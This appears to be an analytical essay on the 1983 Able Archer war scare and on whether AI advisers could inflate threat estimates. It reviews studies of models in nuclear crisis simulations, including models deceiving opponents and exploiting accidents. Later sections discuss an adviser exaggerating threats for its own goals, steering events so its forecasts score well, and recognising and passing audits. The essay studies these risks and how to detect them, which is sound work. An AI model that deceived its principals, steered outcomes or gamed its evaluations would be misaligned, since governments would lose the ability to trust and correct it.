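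The Board thought Soviet military leaders may have been seriously worried. In Warsaw Pact exercises, a NATO surprise attack always began under cover of a large training manoeuvre. The 1983 exercise also had new features. NATO rehearsed moving up through several stages of alert instead of staying at the highest one throughout, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. The Soviets flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions, moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them, and stopped all other flying from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat.

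The Board concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger" without meaning to. But it admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) treats the Board's report as the strongest evidence that the danger was real, because no other study had access to all the American intelligence files. Those files, however, are better evidence of what Soviet forces did than of what Soviet leaders believed.

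Miles searched Eastern records for evidence of what the leaders believed. An East German military report described the exercise's scenario in advance and said that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the international situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters saw no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Former Soviet officers and officials told interviewers that nobody had expected an attack. They may have wanted to seem calmer than they had been, but the Politburo's records do not depend on the interviewees' memories.

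Gordievsky recalled that Moscow sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November suggesting that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. No copy has turned up. The historian Mark Kramer thinks KGB sources reported rumours about the exercise and Gordievsky misinterpreted them. Miles argues that claims that war nearly broke out depend directly or indirectly on Gordievsky's account.

According to Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, American signals intelligence detected the alert and Gordievsky knew nothing about it, so the evidence for it does not depend on him. Perroots was intelligence chief for US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise, and his memorandum is in a volume of documents that the State Department released after Miles's article. In East Germany, the order required fighter-bomber divisions to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it at 30 minutes' notice. If it applied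 to every regiment there, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. In Poland, the alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

Miles accepts that some units raised their readiness, but sees this as a routine way of showing NATO that the Soviet Union was prepared. That would be an odd way to send a message, because the Soviets concealed many of the measures and the Americans took about a week to notice that flying had stopped. Miles also says the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, whereas frightened commanders would have kept their forces ready. This argument is weaker if the alert lasted longer, and the Board says only that it had evidently ended by 11 November.

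Much of the disagreement is about different people, since the strongest evidence of alarm concerns air force units and the strongest evidence of calm concerns the Politburo. Commanders can also prepare for an attack without deciding how likely it is, as Israel's did in May 1967. The State Department concludes that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently to this exercise than to earlier ones, but that the reason is still unclear. The available evidence does not show that RYaN's reports caused the alert.

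### The alert that the Americans did not answer

Perroots read the first report of the alert in East Germany on the morning of 5 November. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots advised against it because he did not think there was enough evidence, and said they would watch the situation carefully. The Americans did not respond, so the loop gain was zero. The Soviet units returned to normal several days later.

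An American alert might have looked like what the KGB was searching for. According to Gordievsky, KGB analysts expected an attack to begin from a NATO alert stage called State Orange, which American forces were simulating when Perroots gave his advice. If those forces had started arming real aircraft, Soviet observers would have had genuine preparations to report, and the exercise would have been much harder to distinguish from an attack. Nobody can say whether the Soviets would have responded with a wider alert or their leaders would have stepped in to calm things down.

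Perroots was restrained partly because he did not know how serious the alert was. The report about nuclear preparations in Poland did not appear until December, and Perroots wrote that he was not sure what he would have advised if he had known at the time what he learned later. The analysts who reviewed his memorandum noted the paradox that he believed he had made the right judgement for the wrong reasons. They also recorded his concern that another officer, even with better intelligence, might recommend an alert.

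On its own, more information about the Soviet aircraft could therefore have made a spiral more likely. Minter and Perroots would also have needed to know that the Soviets might be afraid of them. The Board found that the officers running the exercise had received no guidance about that possibility.

### Did the alarm change American behaviour?

The reports from London show a feedback loop only within the KGB. British blood drives and cruise-missile exercises would have happened whether or not anyone reported them to Moscow. The programme also continued after relations improved. In September 1987, a report on signs of a surprise nuclear attack discussed NATO's elimination of intermediate and tactical nuclear missiles.

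The Soviet Union took military precautions in these years, but they are weak evidence that RYaN's reports had persuaded its leaders. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours. By the mid-1980s they could launch in 20 minutes. But the navy began shortening the time in 1980, before Andropov announced RYaN. The precautions and the programme could both have come from an existing worry about American weapons.

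Some of that worry had a real basis, since the United States was building more accurate missiles that could threaten Soviet forces in their silos. American agencies may also have added to it by accident. The Board quotes the FBI as saying that some double agents had passed on material that could be taken to show that the United States intended to strike first.

There is no good evidence that Soviet alarm made the United States more hostile. NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy the missiles that arrived in late 1983, so the deployment was not a response to RYaN. In two 1984 estimates, American intelligence analysts dismissed the Soviet talk of war as propaganda. They failed to see how threatening American measures looked, which was the mistake Jervis warned about, but their dismissal also meant that the Americans saw little need to prepare for a frightened Soviet Union.

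If the alarm changed American policy, it probably made it more conciliatory. A week after Able Archer, President Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack them. In *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, Torigian (2021) says that Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare was part of why he sought a more stable relationship, even though Miles thinks there was no such scare. Soviet fear would then have made the United States more reassuring, whereas in a spiral it would have made the United States more threatening. Gordievsky's reports to the British had removed some of the secrecy on which Acemoglu and Wolitzky's conflict trap depends.

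Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, disagreed that the war scare had caused Reagan's turn towards diplomacy. In a 1988 interview recorded in the State Department volume, he said Reagan had long planned to build up American strength first and return to diplomacy in his second term. Reagan had thought the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be afraid, and that neither possibility should sway the United States. Jones and colleagues report that a CIA memorandum on Soviet war preparations alarmed Reagan in June 1984, and that he called the events "really scary". But the memorandum could not have started his turn towards diplomacy, because he had already given the speech that marked it in January.

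## Could an AI adviser supply the alarm?

The KGB needed officers in many countries to fill in RYaN's checklists. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can summarise large numbers of reports in minutes. It could start a spiral only if a government used it to judge a rival, the model overstated the rival's hostility, and leaders acted on its reports. There is good evidence that governments use AI in intelligence work, but much less on whether models overestimate threats. Experiments on whether people believe the models have tested cadets and members of the public, not leaders.

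### Where governments already use AI

The United States used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in its 2026 war with Iran. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who write about AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks that the Pentagon was giving such uses priority over nuclear ones.

Much of what is publicly known concerns targeting. The American military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sources to identify possible targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that an army corps using Maven needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days.

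State A's adviser judges whether a government means to use a missile launcher, which is a different task from finding one. Less is known about the use of AI for such judgments, though Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that developers are already working on language-model tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and choose courses of action.

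*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan to use AI in missile warning. The software would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Such software could prevent false alarms as well as cause them. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program to rule out false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. But sensors cannot measure a rival's intentions in the same way, and Agahi warns that AI may lack the political context needed to judge whether a launch is a real threat.

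Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). China and the United States publicly agreed on this in November 2024. In a survey of 111 security professionals, most of whom had worked for the American government, 96 per cent said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*).

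These commitments cover the decision to use a weapon, not the assessment that leads to it. In the State A example, people gave every order, and the adviser only told them how hostile B was. According to the foreword to the survey report, AI is entering the sensing, warning and decision-support parts of nuclear command, even though policy keeps it out of launch decisions. A government could therefore honour its commitment and still act on an inflated alarm from an AI adviser.

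### How models behave in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

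In every game at least one side used nuclear signalling, such as raising its nuclear alert, and in 95 per cent of games both did. The options included eight concessions, ranging from minimal to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. So the models mostly treated aggression as a strategic complement, the condition under which alarm can reinforce itself.

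Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model. The rival saw the action but could not tell that it was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games, and models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. After one, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its rival might now think it unpredictable and that it could use this to its advantage. Secrecy about a mistake also sustains Acemoglu and Wolitzky's conflict trap, and in Payne's game the side that knew about the mistake had a reason to keep it secret.

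Recognising a spiral did not reliably lead Claude to de-escalate. In one game, it noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for plans to strike first, and de-escalated. In another, it described a dangerous spiral and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign, arguing that backing down would teach every rival that pressure worked.

The set-up encouraged some of this. Payne wrote the scenarios as crises, every game had a winner, and the instructions described one leader as tolerant of risk. Deadlines also made a large difference. In a typical game, GPT-5.2 peaked at 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is full nuclear war. Developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones, which may behave differently.

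Jensen and colleagues tested models in a role closer to an adviser's. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action, asking each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of its answers. The researchers did not collect answers from human experts, so these figures do not show whether the models are more hawkish than the officials they would advise.

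On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. For three of the eight models, the rate also rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Either the stated danger or the mention of a strike could have caused the rise. If the danger caused it, an adviser like this might amplify an alarm that came from somewhere else.

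All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On its own, this random variation is as likely to make a report too calm as too alarming, but it inflates the threat if staff pass on only the most worrying version. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of producing an alarming report from a given set of evidence, running it five times and forwarding the most alarming result raises the chance that leaders receive an alarm to 41 per cent.

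Users can also change a model's tendencies quite easily. Elbaum and Panter ran a war game in which a small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries. Adding an instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the model's average escalation score by 57 per cent. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. Their result is encouraging, but they tested only one model, and a badly worded instruction could presumably raise the score just as easily.

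### Do models overestimate threats?

An AI adviser supplies a false alarm only if it overestimates the threat from a rival. These experiments mostly tested what models would do, not how dangerous they judged a rival to be. A model can recommend threats even when it judges its rival accurately, and it can exaggerate a rival's hostility but still recommend caution.

Payne's game does contain some evidence about estimates, because the models had to forecast each other's moves. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' next actions by 43 points on the escalation scale, Claude's errors nearly cancelled out, and Gemini overestimated by 55 points. Both sides moved at the same time, so a forecast could not affect the rival's move it was compared with. An auditor of State A would rarely have such a clean comparison. Even in the game, though, earlier forecasts had influenced earlier moves, which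 shaped the rest of play.

Nemkova (2026) ran a more direct test in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*. Two older models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, predicted whether, over the next 30 days, deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level, given only the country's name and the dates. Nemkova sorted 22 countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event. The table compares the number of actual escalations with the number each model predicted. The approximate figures were calculated from the accuracy scores Nemkova reports.

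| News coverage per event | Cases | Escalations that happened | Predicted by Llama | Predicted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (such as Myanmar and Somalia) | 210 | 53 | 210 | about 145 |
| Medium (such as Ukraine and Lebanon) | 330 | 74 | about 211 | about 128 |
| High (such as Iran and Israel) | 120 | 5 | about 35 | 0 |

Overall, Llama predicted escalation about three and a half times as often as it happened, and GPT-4o about twice as often. But GPT-4o never predicted it for the countries with the most coverage, where it happened five times, including in Israel in October 2023. The models' predictions seem to have depended on a country's reputation rather than on whether a particular month looked worse than the last. When Nemkova gave them recent counts of violent events, their scores got worse everywhere except in the high-coverage countries.

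A yes-or-no answer is an imperfect measure of inflation, since a forecaster who thinks a missed war is worse than a false alarm may say yes even when escalation is unlikely. A simple statistical model that Nemkova adjusted to catch rare escalations also predicted about twice as many escalations as occurred, though its forecasts were more accurate. Most of these conflicts were also inside countries, while State A's adviser has to judge another government. The test's advantage is that the forecasts could not have affected the fighting, so the record of deaths is an independent check on them.

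Other evidence suggests that models can understate danger. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, asked models to analyse the early stages of the 2026 war with Iran using only the news available at each point. All the events came after the models' training had ended, so the training data could not have included the outcome. Some models predicted escalation before the fighting began. Once it had begun, they tended to predict rapid containment, and only later described a longer, more entrenched conflict.

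Models may also be less likely than people to infer bad motives. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) gave models and people a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is committing fraud. When the doctor reported the fraud, the models, including four recent Claude models, inferred less self-interest and less desire to harm the colleague than people did. If this carried over to states, an AI adviser would attribute less malice to B than a human analyst would.

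However, the models' charitable readings depended on the details of the story. Wu and Shi gave Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, a similar story about an insurance employee and asked it to complete a sentence about the employee's motive. At most 1 per cent of its answers mentioned a wish to harm colleagues, compared with 8 to 16 per cent for people. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. An intelligence file on a long-standing rival records many grudges, so an AI adviser that reads one may not interpret the rival's motives charitably.

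The direction of the error varies with the model, the country and the information provided, so these results do not show that language models generally exaggerate threats. An AI adviser could still raise an inflated alarm, but a government could not predict from these results whether its own adviser would overstate or understate a particular rival's hostility.

### Would leaders believe it?

Psychologists call relying too heavily on automated advice automation bias. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university and had taken the same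 test in 2022.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials in which the advice was correct; when it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. Both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, and they rejected good advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' better result, though they cannot prove it with this study design.

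If leaders were this stubborn, they would ignore many false alarms. But the participants could check the shape of the wings and tail against a guide. The researchers left out the harder rounds, in which one feature was hidden and nobody could check the advice. Leaders trying to judge B's intentions can rarely check the advice they get.

Leaders would also know the adviser's reputation. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when the system helping them is consistently accurate. A good record could therefore make leaders more likely to accept the occasional false alarm, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model.

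An AI adviser can also argue for its assessment. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI can change people's behavior as well as their stated opinions.

Hidden persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

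Suppose an adviser could move leaders' estimates of a rival by the same amounts. In an earlier example, A's leaders thought there was a 20 per cent chance that B was aggressive, and would arm if their estimate passed one third. One open conversation would raise their estimate to 41 per cent, enough to make them arm, while eight weeks of hidden argument would raise it only to 21 per cent. An adviser that warns openly therefore looks more dangerous than one that slips its warnings into other conversations, although colleagues can challenge an open warning more easily.

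Even a small shift could do harm between rivals with a high loop gain, since their reactions would multiply it. The experiment may also understate what an adviser could do, because the chatbot had to argue against opinions that people already held. Leaders who ask how many of B's brigades are ready to move may have no prior opinion, and will use the figure they receive. A threat rating that rose by 2 per cent a month would be 27 per cent higher after a year, and staff who compared each report only with the previous one might not notice. The experiment also did not test an adviser that tells people what they already believe, as an alarmist adviser to suspicious leaders would.

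Unlike survey subjects, leaders have other intelligence agencies, experienced staff and often years of dealing with the rival, all of which could protect them. Those safeguards work only if the other sources are independent. If several agencies use the same model, or models trained on much the same material, their agreement could mislead leaders as repeated reports from Curveball did.

### Bias or purpose?

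An AI adviser can inflate a threat without having a motive to do so. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a strategy game. The country was already winning, and its opponent could not retaliate. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English, but in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The study tested recommendations rather than threat estimates, but it shows that a detail with no strategic meaning can change a model's advice. Developers could also accidentally bias a model toward alarm by rewarding it for warnings that come true, since some warnings help cause the threats they predict.

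Even if an AI adviser has no purpose of its own, people could use it to manufacture alarm. An official who wants a larger army could instruct it to assume the worst, and a third country could plant forged documents for it to read. Professionals worry about forgeries in particular. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 55 per cent put AI-generated intelligence that influences decisions among the top threats from AI-enabled information operations.

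More troubling, an adviser might exaggerate to reach a goal of its own, such as making frightened leaders rely on it more. No AI adviser is publicly known to have done this to a government it served, though a successful deception would be hard to discover. Payne's simulation shows that models can deceive. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. At middle levels, 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. But Claude was deceiving an opponent in a game that allowed bluffing. The simulation did not test whether it would mislead leaders it was supposed to help, which would be a different kind of act.

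The adviser's reasons make no difference to B, but they matter when A's leaders try to correct the problem. If the leaders learn that a biased adviser always reports 10 units too much, they can subtract 10. But an adviser that is trying to make them arm may notice the correction and add 20 instead.

Baliga and Sjöström's provocateur speaks only when A's leader is wavering. An adviser with a similar goal would exaggerate most when leaders were undecided, which suggests one way to tell it from an adviser that is only biased. An auditor could give the adviser the same evidence about B several times, changing only the description of A's leaders, and see whether the threat estimate changed. A difference would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, since models also respond to irrelevant details. A capable adviser might also recognise the test and behave well during it.

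Another approach is to look inside the model. Wu and Shi trained simple detectors, called probes, to measure how strongly Gemma represented a motive internally, and compared this with the rating it gave. Its low ratings for malice matched the probe readings, so it was not understating malice. But it rated the doctor's sense of duty well above what the probes found. An auditor might use the same method to check whether an adviser reports more hostility than it represents. This would require access to the model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for the Claude models in the study. A gap would also not prove that the adviser had a goal, because Gemma overstated the doctor's sense of duty with nothing obvious to gain.

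## Why can a good forecasting record hide the problem?

State A's adviser can frighten A's leaders into actions that make its forecasts come true. When its forecasts are then compared with what happened, it may score better on common measures of accuracy than an honest adviser would. The same comparison works for weather forecasters because their forecasts don't change the weather.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

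A performative prediction changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that judges a loan applicant risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

Machine-learning theory had mostly assumed that predictions don't affect the outcomes they predict. Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and measured a model's error on the outcomes that follow from its use. In a survey of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that a model can then predict well either by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means moving the world to a state where the model's errors are smaller. The final error rate does not show how much each contributed.

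In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would lead people to act in ways that made it wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one possible forecast will still be right after it is published, if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. But the outcome it correctly predicts may be far from what would have happened without it.

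Engineers usually retrain a model when its accuracy slips. If outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model, which is much like having a loop gain below 1, repeated retraining settles on a "performatively stable" model, one that fits the data its own use produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because those data never contradict the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even settle on the model with the largest error of any available. Retraining State A's adviser on B's recent behaviour could therefore remove the adviser's visible errors without removing the tension it has caused.

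### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20 per cent chance happen 20 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score also takes account of how informative the forecasts are. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means forecasters who cannot influence the outcome do best on average by reporting what they believe.

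Suppose B mobilises in 20 per cent of months when A's leaders receive no warning. An adviser that forecasts 20 per cent every month receives a penalty of 0.64 in months when B mobilises and 0.04 in the others, an average of 0.16. The table compares this with the results of exaggerated warnings. It assumes that when the leaders act on a warning, this raises B's rate to the figure in the warning.

| Forecast | Do A's leaders act on it? | B's actual rate | Calibrated? | Average penalty |
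|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 60% | No | 20% | No | 0.32 |
| 60% | Yes | 60% | Yes | 0.24 |
| 95% | No | 20% | No | 0.72 |
| 95% | Yes | 95% | Yes | 0.05 |

If the leaders ignore the adviser, its record soon shows that it exaggerates. If they act on a 60 per cent warning, the adviser becomes perfectly calibrated, although its Brier score is still worse than the honest adviser's. If they act on a 95 per cent warning, it is calibrated and has by far the best score in the table, but B mobilises nearly five times as often as it otherwise would.

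Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can shape outcomes and still pass demanding tests of calibration. To someone looking at the data, such a forecaster seems to be "just a great predictor" with no influence on outcomes.

### What the score rewards

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the average Brier penalty into two parts. If f is the forecast and p is the true chance of the event, then:

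average penalty = (p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the forecaster's error. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which is greatest when p is 50 per cent and disappears when p is 0 or 100 per cent. Most forecasters can reduce only the first part, but one who can influence the event can also reduce the second by making the outcome more certain. In the example, any self-fulfilling warning above 80 per cent scores better than an honest forecast of 20 per cent.

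The score does not favour alarm as such, because a reliably peaceful border is as easy to predict as a reliably dangerous one. If a forecast of 5 per cent persuaded A's leaders to pull back their units, and B's rate fell to 5 per cent as a result, the adviser's score would again average 0.05. Alarm is the easier way to a good score if A can frighten B more easily than calm it, perhaps because much of B's hostility does not depend on what A does.

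Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that recalls Merton's bank. A newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Given the paper's assumptions about how readers respond, three forecasts would match the true chance of a run once published: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The Brier penalty is 0.09 for the 10 and 90 per cent forecasts and 0.24 for the 60 per cent forecast. But the lowest penalty, about 0.05, goes to a forecast that a run is certain, which would make the true chance about 95 per cent. An AI that aimed only for the best score would therefore make a run very likely and still overstate its chance.

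A scoring rule is strictly proper if only the honest forecast scores best when forecasts have no influence on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every such rule gives a dishonest forecast the best score in some cases where forecasts do have influence. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a rule that keeps the dishonesty as small as they like, but it makes accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can keep the dishonesty arbitrarily small.

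### Would an adviser learn to steer?

These results assume a forecaster that chooses its forecast based on how people will react to it. An AI system might have the same incentive and never discover it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of this. A system had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But guessing more than 0.5 for the second number made the first easier to predict in the next round, so the system could accept a worse score now to get a better one later.

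Systems trained in the ordinary way almost never learned to steer. Krueger and colleagues then trained many systems side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the surviving systems often did learn to steer, although the measure of performance had not changed.

A ministry that tries several AI advisers and keeps those with the best records selects in a similar way. In the mobilisation example, small adjustments to a single adviser would not make it alarmist, because a self-fulfilling warning of 30 or 40 per cent scores worse than an honest forecast of 20 per cent. But selection among very different advisers could skip these middle values and pick one that forecasts 95 per cent.

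*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes other routes. A model might search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Or it might learn from historical data, which it could not influence, and then behave differently once it detected that people were acting on its forecasts.

Developers already train models on scores of this kind. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes AI agents that forecast real events and receive the negative of the Brier penalty as their reward. If nobody acts on the agents' forecasts, this training cannot reward them for steering events. It could if a developer trained an adviser on forecasts that a government had acted on.

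Such training can also cause trouble without any steering. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that prolonged training on outcomes can push a model's forecasts towards 0 or 100 per cent. An adviser with this fault might issue extreme warnings by mistake, and leaders who acted on them could make them come true.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

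Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that answers questions as if nobody would read the answers. An automatic system hides a few randomly chosen forecasts from everyone and scores them once the outcomes are known. The AI receives no reward for the forecasts that people read, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers.

The test used 26 fictional companies whose profits rose when the AI forecast high profits. One company would have made 6 with no published forecast, but made 7.8 when the AI published a forecast of 6. The AI learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but its published forecasts stayed wrong because publishing them changed the profits. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company, but nothing led the AI to give it.

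This would help State A, because the adviser would report something closer to the 20 per cent that leaders need to know. But the leaders would have to go without some forecasts, possibly during a crisis. They also could not ask a second adviser the same question, because that adviser's answer might influence events instead. If State A hid one monthly forecast in twenty, the adviser would receive a score less than once a year.

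Hiding a forecast also does not undo the effects of earlier ones. In the worked example with a loop gain of 0.49, a single false report still raised B's hostility by 2.4 units in the following period. A forecast hidden in that period would be scored against the behavior of a rival the adviser had already frightened.

Another approach, which lets leaders receive every forecast, is to ask the AI to imagine that its answer will have no influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests this, but warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the AI's training data, any probability could appear valid. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a predictor whose answers depend only on its data and assumptions, whatever effects they may have. This would remove the predictor's motive to steer events, but a warning that mistakenly overstated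 the threat could still fulfil itself.

### Setting forecasters against each other

A's leaders could instead ask what B will do under each of their options. The adviser's forecast can affect which option they choose, but not how B responds to that option. Suppose B mobilises 20 per cent of the time if A holds back and 95 per cent of the time if A deploys. If an honest adviser reports this, the leaders hold back and the adviser averages a penalty of 0.16. A dishonest adviser gives the correct figure for deployment but says that B will mobilise 99 per cent of the time if A holds back. The leaders then deploy because mobilisation seems slightly less likely that way, and the adviser averages a penalty of 0.05. Nobody tests the false forecast, because A did not hold back.

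Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and subtracting the others' average score from each one's own. A forecaster then gains nothing by making B more predictable, because doing so improves the rivals' scores equally. If a second adviser honestly says 20 per cent for holding back, and the leaders go by the more favourable forecast for each option, they hold back and the dishonest adviser loses heavily. Hudson proves that this method leads to honest forecasts for the best option, and that a scoring rule without this zero-sum property can guarantee the same result only if it favours some outcomes over others.

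Hudson tested this in a simulation with eight possible actions, using a training method that deliberately let models learn how their forecasts would affect the user's choice. Models trained only for their own accuracy steered users towards predictable actions, while models trained to compete gave better forecasts across all the actions and better results for users. But the simulation was very simple, and the proof assumes that all forecasters know the truth. If two advisers share the same exaggerated belief, neither can gain by exposing the other. The options must also be specific, because if "deploy" could mean two battalions or twenty, a forecast can still influence which the leaders choose. And frightened leaders may be unwilling to rely on the more reassuring of two forecasts.

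Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the forecaster's error and leaving out the unpredictability of the event. An honest forecast of 20 per cent and a self-fulfilling one of 95 per cent would then both receive a penalty of zero, so the adviser would no longer gain from raising the alarm but would not lose either. An auditor would also need several comparable cases to estimate the true rate, and governments rarely face the same crisis twice.

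### Harmful models with good records in medicine

Doctors face a similar problem when they use prediction models to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital adopts a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows. It then treats only the patients predicted to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

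Suppose half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones, and that with treatment, 60 per cent of the slow group and 40 per cent of the fast group survive for six months. If the fast group goes untreated, its survival falls to 20 per cent. Researchers often judge such models by discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. The model's discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients with the worse predictions now die more often.

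Checking calibration would reveal the harm here, because the model still predicts 40 per cent survival for a group in which only 20 per cent survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it did not change treatment or the changes made no difference. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new outcomes, it would predict 20 per cent and look calibrated again.

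State A's auditor could use the same comparison. An adviser that forecasts 60 per cent when B's undisturbed rate is 20 per cent is badly calibrated before anyone acts on its forecasts and well calibrated afterwards. If its calibration improves when leaders start following its advice, the auditor therefore has reason to be suspicious, though the developers might also have improved the adviser at that time.

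The medical result comes from mathematics and simulations, not patient records. It covers a simple case with two groups and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test would be a trial in which randomly chosen doctors receive the model's predictions and the others do not. A government has only one set of leaders, so it cannot easily run such a trial.

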